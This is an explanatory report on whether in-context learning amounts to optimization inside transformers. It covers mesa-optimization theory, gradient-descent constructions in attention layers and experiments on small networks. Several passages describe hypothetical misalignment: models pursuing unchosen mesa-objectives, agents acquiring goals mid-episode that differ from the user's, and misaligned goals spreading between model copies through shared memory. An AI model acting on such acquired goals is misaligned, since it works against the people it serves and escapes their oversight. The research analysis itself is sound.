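# In-context learning as optimization, and whether an AI agent could acquire an objective within one context

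## What the question is and what it assumes

A model learns in context when it gets better at a task because of what is in its input, without any change to its weights. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, do this constantly. For example, a model does a task better after a user shows it a few worked examples. Since about 2022, theory and experiments have linked this ability to optimization. In some settings, a trained network runs its own learning algorithm, something close to gradient descent, as it computes its output. AI safety researchers were already concerned that a trained system might itself be an optimizer, with an objective nobody chose. An AI agent may now work on a single task for days, reading the results of its own actions as it goes. This report examines whether a learning process inside the agent could give it a goal partway through the task that it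 did not have at the start.

### Learning without changing the weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, to reduce the error between each prediction and the token that actually came next. The developer freezes the weights when training ends, but the network still computes many other numbers, called activations, each time it runs. Activations depend on both the input and the weights, and they don't carry over to the next user's conversation.

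Attention is the part of a transformer that lets the activations at one token draw on those at earlier tokens. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and adds up their values, with a value counting for more when its key matches the query well. The matrices that produce these vectors are weights, but the vectors themselves are activations, so a model has to hold whatever it learns from its input in temporary numbers like these.

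Given the prompt "river → R5, lantern → L7, apple → A5, copper →", a capable model continues with "C6", the word's initial followed by its number of letters. It could not work out that answer from "copper →" alone. The three examples made the answer possible without changing the model's weights, and the rule does not carry over to a new conversation.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of open problems, describes two families of explanation for in-context learning. One is that training gives the model pattern-matching heuristics, and the prompt selects the right one. The other is that training gives the model a learning algorithm, which then runs on whatever the prompt contains. Either could explain the copper prompt, since the model may have seen letter-count codes before or may work out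 the rule from the prompt. Anwar and colleagues also observe that the pattern-matching theories cover only learning from worked examples, although models learn from interactive feedback too. This is a large gap for agents, because much of what they read is feedback on their own actions.

### Trained models as optimizers

The vocabulary for the second family comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also exclude image classifiers in general, because training has optimized them to make few errors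 but they do no optimizing themselves.

The base optimizer is the training process that sets a model's weights, usually some form of gradient descent. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that carries out optimization of its own. Hubinger and colleagues offer "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", so the term means optimization one level below. It refers to the whole network, and they warn against picturing a subsystem or a separate agent inside it. The mesa-objective is the objective that a mesa-optimizer pursues. Programmers specify what training rewards, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective. The base optimizer keeps whatever inner objective happened to produce good scores in training.

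In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described a developer who trains a model on small mazes, rewards it for reaching the exit, and marks every exit with a green arrow. The developer then tries the model on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may still be very good at mazes but go to the arrow instead of the exit. Its behavior in training could not have shown which of the two it had learned to seek. Hubinger therefore argues for defining optimizers by their mechanism. Two networks can behave identically in training, one by searching and the other by using heuristics, and then behave differently on new inputs. However, this definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that researchers would struggle to establish whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because they understand the insides of networks poorly and have no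 precise general definition of "optimizer".

Why would training produce such a thing at all? The paper has a small model of this. Suppose an environment comes in N varieties, each of which calls for its own policy, and suppose training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself at run time uses up f(x) of the budget, and training has to spread the remainder over all N varieties. Each variety then receives

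(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second does not, so in a varied enough environment the best use of the budget is a network that does its own optimizing on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it is. But the text that language models train on contains far more situations than training could prepare for one at a time, which makes the argument at least suggestive for in-context learning.

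In this picture, the base optimizer finds the mesa-objective during training, and it is then stored in the weights. The paper does touch on what may happen later. It lists running a system for longer than in training among the shifts that could bring out different behavior, and it identifies the ability to store and recall information as a factor that favors mesa-optimization. An objective that forms after training, while the weights are frozen, goes beyond this picture. This report calls such an objective an episode-acquired objective, meaning a goal that is absent when an episode begins, arises from what happens in it, and guides later actions in it. A goal here is an outcome that a system steers toward by varying its actions as circumstances change.

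### Two uses of "mesa-objective"

Some machine-learning papers have borrowed the 2019 vocabulary for something much tamer. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next element of artificial number sequences. They proposed that the network, as it reads, builds a little model of the sequence and keeps improving it. In the simplest case each observation s follows from the previous one by a fixed matrix that the network does not know. Write Φ for the network's current guess at that matrix. The "mesa-objective" at time t is then

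L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(k+1) − Φ s(k)‖²

with the sum running over every pair of neighboring observations so far. It measures how badly the guess Φ would have missed on the sequence up to now. It ranks guesses by their fit with the past and has no term for anything the network's output might bring about in the world. Below, a quantity of this kind goes by the name "inner loss", and "mesa-objective" keeps its 2019 meaning.

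The double use can mislead people who read both literatures. An earlier paper from the same group, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found that small transformers fit regressions while they process their input. Its abstract describes this with the phrase "trained Transformers become mesa-optimizers", which sounds like a warning to someone who comes from the alignment literature.

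Whether even this meets the 2019 definition is debatable. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible parameters, so gradient descent inside a network would seem to qualify as search. The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is harder to meet. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction for a single attention layer, the weights encode the update step for squared error, but the layer contains no separate objective that one could remove and replace with another.

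### What a long episode adds

An agent, in current usage, is a language model in a loop with software that carries out its actions and returns the results. An episode is one continuous run of an agent on a task, from its first input to its last action, with all carried-over information held in the context. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output, its own earlier outputs included. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, writes the history before step t as

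h(t) = (c, a(0), o(0), …, a(t−1), o(t−1))

where c holds the instructions and tool descriptions, each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. The model chooses its next action on the basis of h(t), and the loop runs until it gives a final response or reaches a step limit. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), which sets up the problem in nearly the same way, makes explicit that the model's parameters are frozen throughout. So the weights are the same at step 5,000 as at step 5. If an agent handles two similar situations differently at those two points, the explanation has to lie in its context, or in the randomness with which models pick their outputs.

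A context can hold a great deal of text. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows for representative models that run from 200,000 tokens to a little over a million, and *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens. Long tasks can exceed even the largest of these windows. The benchmark StuLife simulates a student's academic year as 1,284 consecutive tasks, and a typical episode takes 7,000 to 8,000 interactions with the environment, which *Harness as a Language* (2026) treats as enough to fill the window several times over. In September 2026, early users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported in Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread.

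When the history outgrows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how a summary triggered at a fixed interval, in the middle of a line of reasoning, can erase facts the agent had already verified. These losses may have little effect on performance, though. Belcak and colleagues found that frequent compaction reduced frontier models' accuracy little or not at all across a broad range of tasks, and that performance on long programming tasks did not collapse even when the agent took at most one action per context.

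When a summary replaces earlier text, the episode continues because the summary is still part of the context. But the agent loses any results of in-context learning that were held in the activations for that earlier text. What it learned survives only if the summary states it in words, or if the agent wrote it down somewhere and reads it again. An objective acquired early in a very long run would have to be preserved in one of these ways, perhaps many times.

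The assigned objective also has to last through a long run, and people who set up such runs already treat losing it as a practical hazard. OpenAI's Derrick Choi had the coding agent Codex build a design tool from scratch in a run that took about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and generated about 30,000 lines of code. Choi writes in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (2026) that the most important technique was keeping the specification, plan, constraints and status in files that the agent could revisit, which "prevented drift".

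### The four claims

*A review of in-context learning hypotheses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the worry that if in-context learning is like mesa-optimization, then a language model contains a second optimization process, which may have a different objective. Getting from this worry to an agent that changes its aims in the middle of a job requires four claims.

1. Transformers can learn by optimization in context.
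2. Deployed language models do so.
3. What such a process optimizes can amount to a goal, and not only to a prediction error.
4. An agent can acquire that goal within the episode, and the goal can differ from the one its user assigned.

The following sections test these claims in turn, and some start with much more support than others. To support the claim that transformers *can* optimize in context, researchers have written out weights that make a transformer take gradient steps on its context. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues already called the evidence "overwhelming" for simple supervised tasks, though they noted disagreement about which algorithm the networks run even in linear regression. But they thought it unclear whether and when models trained on real language learn to optimize in context, and they said a key unknown was which inner objectives a transformer can support at all.

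The two later claims are difficult partly because it is hard to know what to look for. An agent can optimize for a long time, and with visible purpose, without having acquired a new goal. The Chinese company Zhipu AI gave its model GLM-5.1 the task of raising the number of search queries per second that a database could answer without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*, the company says the model reviews its own strategy and drops approaches that don't work over hundreds of rounds. Such an agent learns a lot from its context, but it uses what it learns to pursue a target that came with the task.

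*'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a stranger case, a 141-hour Minecraft test. The model got further than any other AI system, but it spent several hours farming potatoes after one of the game's monsters blew it up. It may have acquired a new aim by then, farming may have been a sensible step toward the old one, or the model may have been stuck in a repetitive pattern. As with the maze and the green arrow, the behavior alone does not show which explanation is right.

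The chain is also only one route to its conclusion. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motivations could take up misaligned goals in rare situations that occur only in deployment, such as being given an unusually ambitious real-world task, and that pre-release tests would miss this. The goals might then pass to other copies of the model through shared code or memory files. The post judged consistent, adversarial misalignment by this path "quite unlikely right now", because models were then too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

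That argument doesn't require gradient descent inside the network. A model might come to act on a goal much as it takes on a writing style, by continuing what its context already contains. If so, an agent could acquire a new objective even if the first three claims were false. It is also possible that every deployed model fits regressions in its activations, and that every agent built on one still finishes its episode pursuing exactly what its user asked for.

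## Proofs that a transformer can run gradient descent on its context

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* gives the simplest proof that a transformer *can* optimize in context. The proof is short enough to check by hand and concerns a single layer of linear attention, which is standard attention without the softmax step. Softmax turns the raw match scores between a query and the keys into positive weights that add up to one. Without it, each value is weighted by the dot product of its key with the query.

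### One layer as one gradient step

Suppose the context holds some example pairs, each with an input x(i) and a label y(i), followed by a new input x whose label is missing. The task is to fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to the pairs and then use it to predict the missing label. A common measure of how badly a slope w fits is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x(i) − y(i))²

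The gradient of this loss, meaning the rate at which it rises as w rises, is

Σ (w x(i) − y(i)) x(i)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times a small step size η, from w. If w starts at 0, the term w x(i) drops out and the slope after one step is η Σ y(i) x(i). The prediction at the new input is this slope times x:

η Σ y(i) (x(i) x)

This is also the formula for linear attention. The key of each example is its input, the value is its label, the query is the new input, and η is a constant in the layer's output matrix. When the inputs are vectors, the product x(i) x becomes a dot product and nothing else changes.

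Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line y = 2x, with a starting slope of 0 and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10, so the new slope is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the prediction at x = 3 is 3. Attention gets to the same number by another route. The match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the weighted sum of the labels is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3. The slope of 1 never appears in the second calculation. (The paper's loss is an average over the pairs, which halves the gradient here. A step size of 0.2 makes up for it.)

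The weights that do this are mostly zeros. Each token stacks an input and its label in one vector. The key and query matrices copy the input and replace the label with zero. The value matrix computes the initial linear model's error on that example, and the output matrix multiplies the result by the step size. The step size is part of the weights, so it is the same for every context.

### Several layers

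The correct answer at x = 3 is 6, so one step leaves half the error. Further layers can take further steps, but there is a difficulty, because no token holds the slope and so there seems to be nothing for the next layer to improve. The paper's solution is to change the labels instead. If a step changes the slope by Δw, the new error on an example is

(w + Δw) x(i) − y(i) = w x(i) − (y(i) − Δw x(i))

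Improving the slope therefore gives the same errors as keeping the old slope and reducing the labels. Each layer subtracts the part of every label that the latest step accounts for, and the next layer applies the same rule to what is left. The new input's token starts with a label of zero and goes through the same subtraction, so it ends up holding the negative of the prediction. Flipping its sign gives the prediction.

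| Layers so far | Labels left in the two example tokens | Prediction at x = 3 | Equivalent slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The slope approaches 2, and the error halves with each layer because 1 − 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = ½. A step size of 0.2 would reach 2 in one step, since 0.2 is one divided by the sum of the squared inputs. But it would fail on the context (1, 2), (3, 6), which lies on the same line, because the slope, starting from 0, would alternate between 4 and 0 forever. Such a layer works well only when its step size roughly suits the scale of the context.

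The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its label, whereas in ordinary text one would follow the other. A separate proposition in the paper shows that one extra attention layer, with or without softmax, can use position information to copy each label into the token of its input. A feed-forward layer before the attention layer can transform the inputs, so that the attention layer can fit curves with the same regression.

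Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) investigated the same hypothesis in parallel in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* They proposed that transformers encode smaller models in their activations and update them as examples appear in the context. Their construction needs several successive layers for each gradient step, while linear attention needs only one layer.

### From labeled pairs to sequences

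A language model reads a sequence rather than labeled pairs, so von Oswald and colleagues adapted the proof by treating each element as the label of the one before it. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the same pairs as before, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict what follows 4.

Their Proposition 1 uses tokens with three parts. At time t the token holds

[Φ₀ s(t), s(t), s(t−1)]

which is a starting guess at the next observation, the current observation and the previous one. Φ₀ is the initial value of the matrix that maps each observation to the next. The key at each position is the previous observation, and the value measures how far the starting guess missed the observation that followed it. The query is the current observation. After one layer of linear attention, the first part of the token becomes

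(Φ₀ − η ∇L(Φ₀)) s(t)

which is the prediction after one gradient step on the inner loss, the squared error over all the pairs so far. With Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the prediction after 1, 2, 4 is 0.1 × (2 × 1×4 + 4 × 2×4) = 4. The right answer, if the doubling continues, is 8.

Every position does this at once, each with its own history. At the position of the 2, the only available pair is (1, 2), so the slope there is 0.2 and the prediction is 0.4. A language model's attention only looks backward, so earlier positions are corrected using slopes fitted to less data. When such layers are stacked, later positions build on those poorer corrections. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this makes the algorithm biased and probably slower than true multi-step gradient descent.

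Proposition 2 avoids the problem by having the layers transform the current observation and leave the stored pairs unchanged. When each input is a single number, the least-squares slope is the sum of the products x(i) y(i) divided by the sum of the squared inputs, here 10/5 = 2. Dividing the current observation, 4, by 5 first gives 0.8, and one gradient step from zero with a step size of 1 then predicts 2 × (1 × 0.8) + 4 × (2 × 0.8) = 8, which is exactly right.

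With vectors, dividing by 5 becomes multiplying by the inverse of a matrix:

(S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s(t)

The columns of S are the past observations, and the I/λ term comes from a penalty that keeps the fitted matrix from growing too large. Linear attention cannot invert a matrix in one layer, but it can multiply by S Sᵀ, which is a sum over tokens in the context, and repeated multiplication can approximate the inverse. In the example, a layer takes an estimate z of 4/5 and adds a tenth of the difference between 4 and 5z. The estimates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8.

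These guesses give predictions of 4, 6 and 7, the same as three ordinary gradient steps. In this plain form, the construction in Proposition 2 saves no layers compared with true gradient descent, but it avoids the bias because the raw observations stay available at every layer. Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a faster version that adds a momentum-like term based on the difference between the last two guesses. They prove that the approximation error falls as the number of layers grows, and that in the limit the transformer reaches the full penalized least-squares solution at every position in parallel.

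### Steps that suit the data

When inputs have several dimensions, a single step size becomes a serious handicap. It has to be small enough for the direction in which the inputs vary most, and progress in the other directions is then slow. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, give an explicit bound for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Their construction needs about

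2κ log(B/2ε)

layers, where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, ε is the permitted error and B depends on the size of the inputs and coefficients. If the inputs have a hundred times more variance in one direction than in another, and the penalty is negligible, κ is about 100. Getting within 1% of the largest possible prediction then takes more than 900 layers. This is the size of one particular construction, so a cleverer one might need fewer.

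One remedy is to replace the step size with a matrix, called a preconditioner, that stretches the gradient in some directions and shrinks it in others. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that L layers of linear attention can perform L steps of the form

w ← w − A ∇L(w)

with a separate preconditioner A for each layer, stored in the layer's key and query weights. They also worked out the best A for a one-layer model when the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the true coefficients are random. If the inputs have variance λ(i) in direction i and the context holds n examples, the best multiplier for that direction is, up to a rescaling of the weights,

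1 / ((1 + 1/n) λ(i) + (1/n) Σ λ)

If two directions have variances 4 and 1, the multipliers are close to 0.25 and 1 with a very long context, so the preconditioner nearly cancels the difference in scale. With only ten examples, they are about 0.20 and 0.63. The last term in the formula makes the steps smaller when there is less data.

The preconditioner is fixed in the weights, so it has to suit contexts in general rather than the one at hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes the broader point that a model learning in context runs an algorithm shaped by its training distribution. The weights therefore build in assumptions about the data, and the algorithm can fail when an unusual context violates them, as the step size of 0.2 did on (1, 2), (3, 6).

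### Other losses and nonlinear models

Fitting a straight line with squared error is the easiest case, because the gradient is a simple weighted sum. For other losses, Bai and colleagues rely on ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which replaces softmax in their attention layers. A sum of enough ReLU pieces can approximate almost any smooth curve, including the derivative of a loss. They use this to prove that a transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L gradient steps on a broad class of convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with no false minima), with an error that grows only in proportion to L. This class includes the loss for logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels. A few attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer) are enough for squared error, but for logistic regression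 the bound on the number of heads grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold raises the bound about a hundredfold.

The same paper also covers a nonlinear model, a small neural network with two layers. A transformer with 2L layers can take L approximate gradient steps on the small network's weights, so it can train that network inside its own activations. The guarantee is much weaker than for convex losses. Each step is close to a true gradient step, but a non-convex loss has no single basin to pull small deviations back together, so after many steps the simulated training run may end up far from the real one.

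Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, reached curved functions by changing the way attention measures a match. A kernel is a function K that scores how similar two inputs are. If attention uses K in place of the dot product, then one layer can perform the update

f ← f + r Σ (y(i) − f(x(i))) K(x(i), ·)

Here f is the fitted function and r is a step size. The update adds a bump around each example, and the bump is large where f's error is still large. As in the linear proof, the example tokens carry the remaining errors from layer to layer. Cheng and colleagues show that if the random process that generated the labels has the same kernel, the predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of layers grows.

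### Softmax attention

Almost none of this applies directly to the attention in standard language models, which uses softmax. Softmax exponentiates each match score and divides by the total, and because of that division it is not a kernel in the required sense. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) found a way to include it. The setting is classification with the standard cross-entropy loss, where each example belongs to one of C classes and the model outputs a probability for each class. All input vectors have length one. A common kernel that falls off with the squared distance between two inputs then equals a constant times the exponential of their dot product, which is what softmax computes before it divides.

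They treat the division as part of the step size. The scores are then the result of one gradient step on a kernel model that starts by rating every class equally likely. The step is smaller when many examples lie close to the new input, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the same data would use the same step size for every new input.

The resulting formula is a weighted vote among the examples in which nearby ones count for more. Statisticians have long known this method as kernel smoothing, so it is debatable how much the word "gradient" explains here. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* discusses the same connection. Both descriptions fit a first step from zero, because the starting model treats all inputs the same and none of its errors depend on anything it has learned. They differ only when a later step corrects the errors of an earlier one. Proofs with several steps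 are therefore stronger evidence than proofs with one on whether transformers can optimize in context.

A theorem of 2026 supplies several steps with softmax, and does it exactly. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider examples with labels +1 and −1 and multiply each input by its label to get a vector z(i). A vector of coefficients θ classifies example i correctly when θ·z(i) is positive. Their inner loss is the average of exp(−θ·z(i)), which punishes confident mistakes heavily. Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives

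− Σ p(i) z(i), where p(i) = exp(−θ·z(i)) / Σ exp(−θ·z(j))

The weights p(i) are exactly softmax weights, so the algorithm needs the division that was an obstacle for the kernel proof. If θ classifies one example correctly with a score of 2 and another is on the decision boundary with a score of 0, the layer puts about 12% of its attention on the first and 88% on the second, then uses those weights to update θ.

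Each layer needs only one attention head and performs one step of gradient descent with no approximation error. After L layers, the direction of θ approaches that of the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Unlike the slope in the linear construction, θ is stored as a vector in one of the tokens, where the next layer reads and improves it. The theorem assumes that the input includes an extra token holding the initial θ, and the transformer outputs θ instead of a label.

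A proof in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) comes closer to text because it deals with discrete symbols. It shows that a transformer can run gradient descent on cross-entropy to predict the next symbol from the last n symbols. The fitted model is a table with a column for each possible run of n symbols. Only the column for the current run affects the next prediction, so attention has to find earlier occurrences of that run and collect the symbols that followed them. The number of layers needed to identify the runs grows with the logarithm of n, and each gradient step then takes one more block. The collecting step is exact if attention is perfectly sharp, which softmax can approximate as closely as desired. The construction as a whole is approximate because it also uses a feed-forward layer that only approximates its part of the calculation. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026)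 has a related theorem for softmax transformers that learn from rewards.

### What existence proofs establish

Each of these constructions shows that some setting of the weights makes a transformer optimize in context, but not that training finds such a setting. The existence of such a setting is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since a transformer can in principle run almost any program. For example, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) treats the network as a general-purpose computer. Its 13-layer transformer carries out any number of gradient steps on a linear model, and a further construction trains a two-layer network by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in neural networks. These results do not imply that language models contain such a computer.

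The linear-attention proof is more suggestive because it needs only one layer, with simple weights made of zeros and identity matrices. Cheng and colleagues also emphasize this simplicity. A few theorems also establish which weights are best for in-context regression. Ahn and colleagues found that the optimum for one layer is a preconditioned gradient step. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proved that when a linear transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, the best weights of a restricted form perform many such steps. But *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) found that for a two-layer model of this kind on two-dimensional data, the best weights also rotate the gradient once the context reaches 15 examples. So even in very small models, the ideal algorithm can differ from textbook gradient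 descent.

Whether an agent could acquire an objective in context depends mostly on which parts of the process the context can change. In the basic constructions, it can change only the fitted model. Replacing the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) with (1, 5), (2, 10) moves the slope toward 5 instead of 2. But the weights fix the loss, so no choice of pairs will make that layer minimize the absolute error, for example, or optimize for a slope that fits badly.

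Bai and colleagues proved that a single transformer can choose among several learning algorithms based on its context. In one construction, it computes a summary statistic of the examples and then runs either linear regression or logistic regression, which have different losses. In another, it fits the data with several penalty strengths, tests each fit on held-out examples, and uses the best. The context therefore does affect the loss, but only by selecting among options already in the weights.

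Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that one small softmax transformer with frozen weights can emulate a broad class of algorithms, including gradient descent and ridge regression, when the prompt specifies which one to run. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, also from 2026, extends the idea to prompts that combine simple subprograms into larger ones. In such a model, the context could supply the loss without any change to the weights. But the prompt has to encode the algorithm in a form that the fixed weights can execute, and the theorems do not show that an agent's ordinary history of actions and tool results would ever contain such an encoding.

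## What small transformers learn when they are trained

Training may or may not produce the weights in these constructions. To find out, researchers train small networks on artificial problems whose best answers they can calculate, then compare the results with a known algorithm. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* found that the simplest network matched gradient descent very closely and that more realistic networks matched it less closely.

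### One layer and one gradient step

Each context in the main experiment held ten examples of a linear relationship. Each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and its label was a weighted sum of those numbers, with no noise. The coefficients were new in every context, so memorizing them would not help the network. The network, a single layer of linear attention, had to predict the label of one more input. For comparison, von Oswald's group searched for the step size that minimized the error of the hand-built layer that performs one gradient step from zero.

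On 10,000 test tasks, the trained layer and the hand-built layer made almost the same predictions. Two different methods can agree on one input by accident, so the group also measured how much each layer's prediction changed when the input changed. These sensitivities, which in a linear attention layer are the fitted coefficients, also agreed almost perfectly.

The group then averaged the two layers' weights, after correcting a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output. The resulting layer had the same error as either original, whereas averaging two networks that work in different ways would usually produce a bad one. Both layers also became inaccurate quickly when the inputs came from a wider range than in training, because their step size was too large. When the group applied each layer repeatedly, both diverged, and both recovered once the group scaled the updates down to 75%.

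So a transformer with one linear layer learns the construction when trained. But such a layer can implement little else, and the group suspects that one gradient step is the best update it can make.

### Deeper networks and softmax

Trained networks with several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The group could still describe them with a modified algorithm, which they called GD++. Each layer takes a gradient step and also changes every input before passing it on:

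x ← x − γ X Xᵀ x

The columns of X are the inputs in the context, and γ is a small number stored in the weights. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. It multiplies each curvature λ of the loss by (1 − γλ)². If the curvatures in two directions are 4 and 1, and γ is 0.1, they become 1.44 and 0.81, so a single step size suits both directions fairly well. The change depends on the inputs in the context, unlike Ahn and colleagues' preconditioner, which is the same for every context.

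GD++ almost perfectly matched both a two-layer network that applied the same weights twice and a five-layer network with separate weights. For the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also raised the error in this case, so the evidence for five layers is mostly about the network's behavior rather than its weights.

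Softmax made the layers approximate gradient descent less closely. A single softmax layer with one attention head could not equal one gradient step, however the group tuned it. When match scores are small, softmax weights each example roughly in proportion to one plus its score, and the "one" adds an unwanted average of all the labels. A second head can subtract most of this error. The trained weights of two-headed layers contained nearly opposite patterns that canceled. Using two heads greatly narrowed the gap but did not close it. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales activations, also made the approximation worse.

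Language models need softmax for another reason, though. When the group put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Its first layer apparently copied each label next to its input, and the group could train the network only when that layer used softmax.

### Predicting the next observation

In later work on sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues generated each sequence by repeatedly multiplying a hidden state by a random matrix, with a new matrix for every sequence. In the simplest version, the transformer received the whole state. In the second, it received only a lower-dimensional projection of the state. In the third, the state also went through a small neural network at each step.

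The constructions for sequences need tokens that hold both the current observation and the previous one. Here each token held only the current observation, so the network had to combine the two itself. To test whether it did, the researchers used probes, which are linear models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but had much larger errors for earlier observations. When the network saw only part of the state, probes recovered the last four observations well. This fits the theory, because it may take several partial observations to determine the next one.

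Other probes tested for gradual optimization. If each layer improves a fitted model, the next observation should be easier to read from the activations at higher layers. It was, and longer contexts also made it easier to read. The same was true of the rescaled observation (S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s(t), which the multi-layer construction computes before its final gradient step. In standard softmax transformers with three and seven layers, prediction error fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network.

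They also found that softmax mattered less here than in the earlier experiments. They replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the observations had enough dimensions, the replacement reduced accuracy very little, except in the first layer, where softmax does the copying.

This evidence is less direct than the comparison of weights for a single layer, because probes would also improve with depth in a network that refined its prediction by some other method. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite studies suggesting that multi-layer attention can run higher-order algorithms such as Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. So the experiments support optimization in a broad sense better than they support plain gradient descent.

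### The same mechanism on a different problem

Von Oswald and colleagues then tested the trained networks on ordinary regression, giving them examples as a sequence x(1), y(1), x(2), y(2) and so on. The networks' errors fell as the number of examples grew, even though their training had included no labeled pairs.

The transformers performed worse than they could have because their first layer pairs every token with the one before it, even when the two belong to different examples. Given the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which lie on the line y = 2x, the layer turns the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6 into the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 6), of which the middle one is spurious. The least-squares slope for all three pairs is 26/14, or about 1.86, instead of 2. Spurious pairs also made the error rise briefly before it fell, a pattern that other researchers have seen in language models. Training a separator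 token to place between examples helped considerably.

The mechanism therefore adapted to the data but kept the same inner loss. It still fitted each token to the one before, although the new problem required fitting only every second pair.

### When training provably arrives at a gradient step

Experiments show the results of particular training runs, but Zheng and colleagues proved where training must end up for one linear attention layer that predicts the next observation in a simple kind of sequence. At each step of the sequence, every coordinate of the observation is multiplied by its own complex number of size one, which rotates the coordinate without changing its size.

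Their condition concerns the first observation of each sequence. It holds, for example, if its coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments. When the condition holds, training converges to a model that performs exactly one gradient step, starting from zero, on the squared error over the context.

Even then, the layer may predict badly. When the first observation is Gaussian, its predictions average only one fifth of the correct value, however long the context. In a long context, the prediction for a coordinate is the correct value multiplied by

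x² / 5σ²

where x is the coordinate's starting value and σ² is the variance of such values. Since x² averages σ², the ratio averages 1/5. A coordinate that starts small needs a larger step than one that starts large, but the weights contain a single step size. If every sequence starts with just one nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, the problem disappears and the layer predicts correctly.

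When the condition does not hold, training generally does not lead to plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved this for sequences that all start from a vector of ones, and the result holds however the weights are initialized. In simulations of that case, the trained weights looked more like a preconditioned gradient step. The proof that training converges to one gradient step assumes that the initial weights have a special diagonal structure, although simulations from random weights led to similar predictions.

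### Recognizing a task instead of learning it

These experiments all drew new tasks from a continuous range, so storing them was pointless. If the tasks repeated, a network could store them in its weights and use the context only to identify the current one. This is task recognition, a competing explanation of in-context learning.

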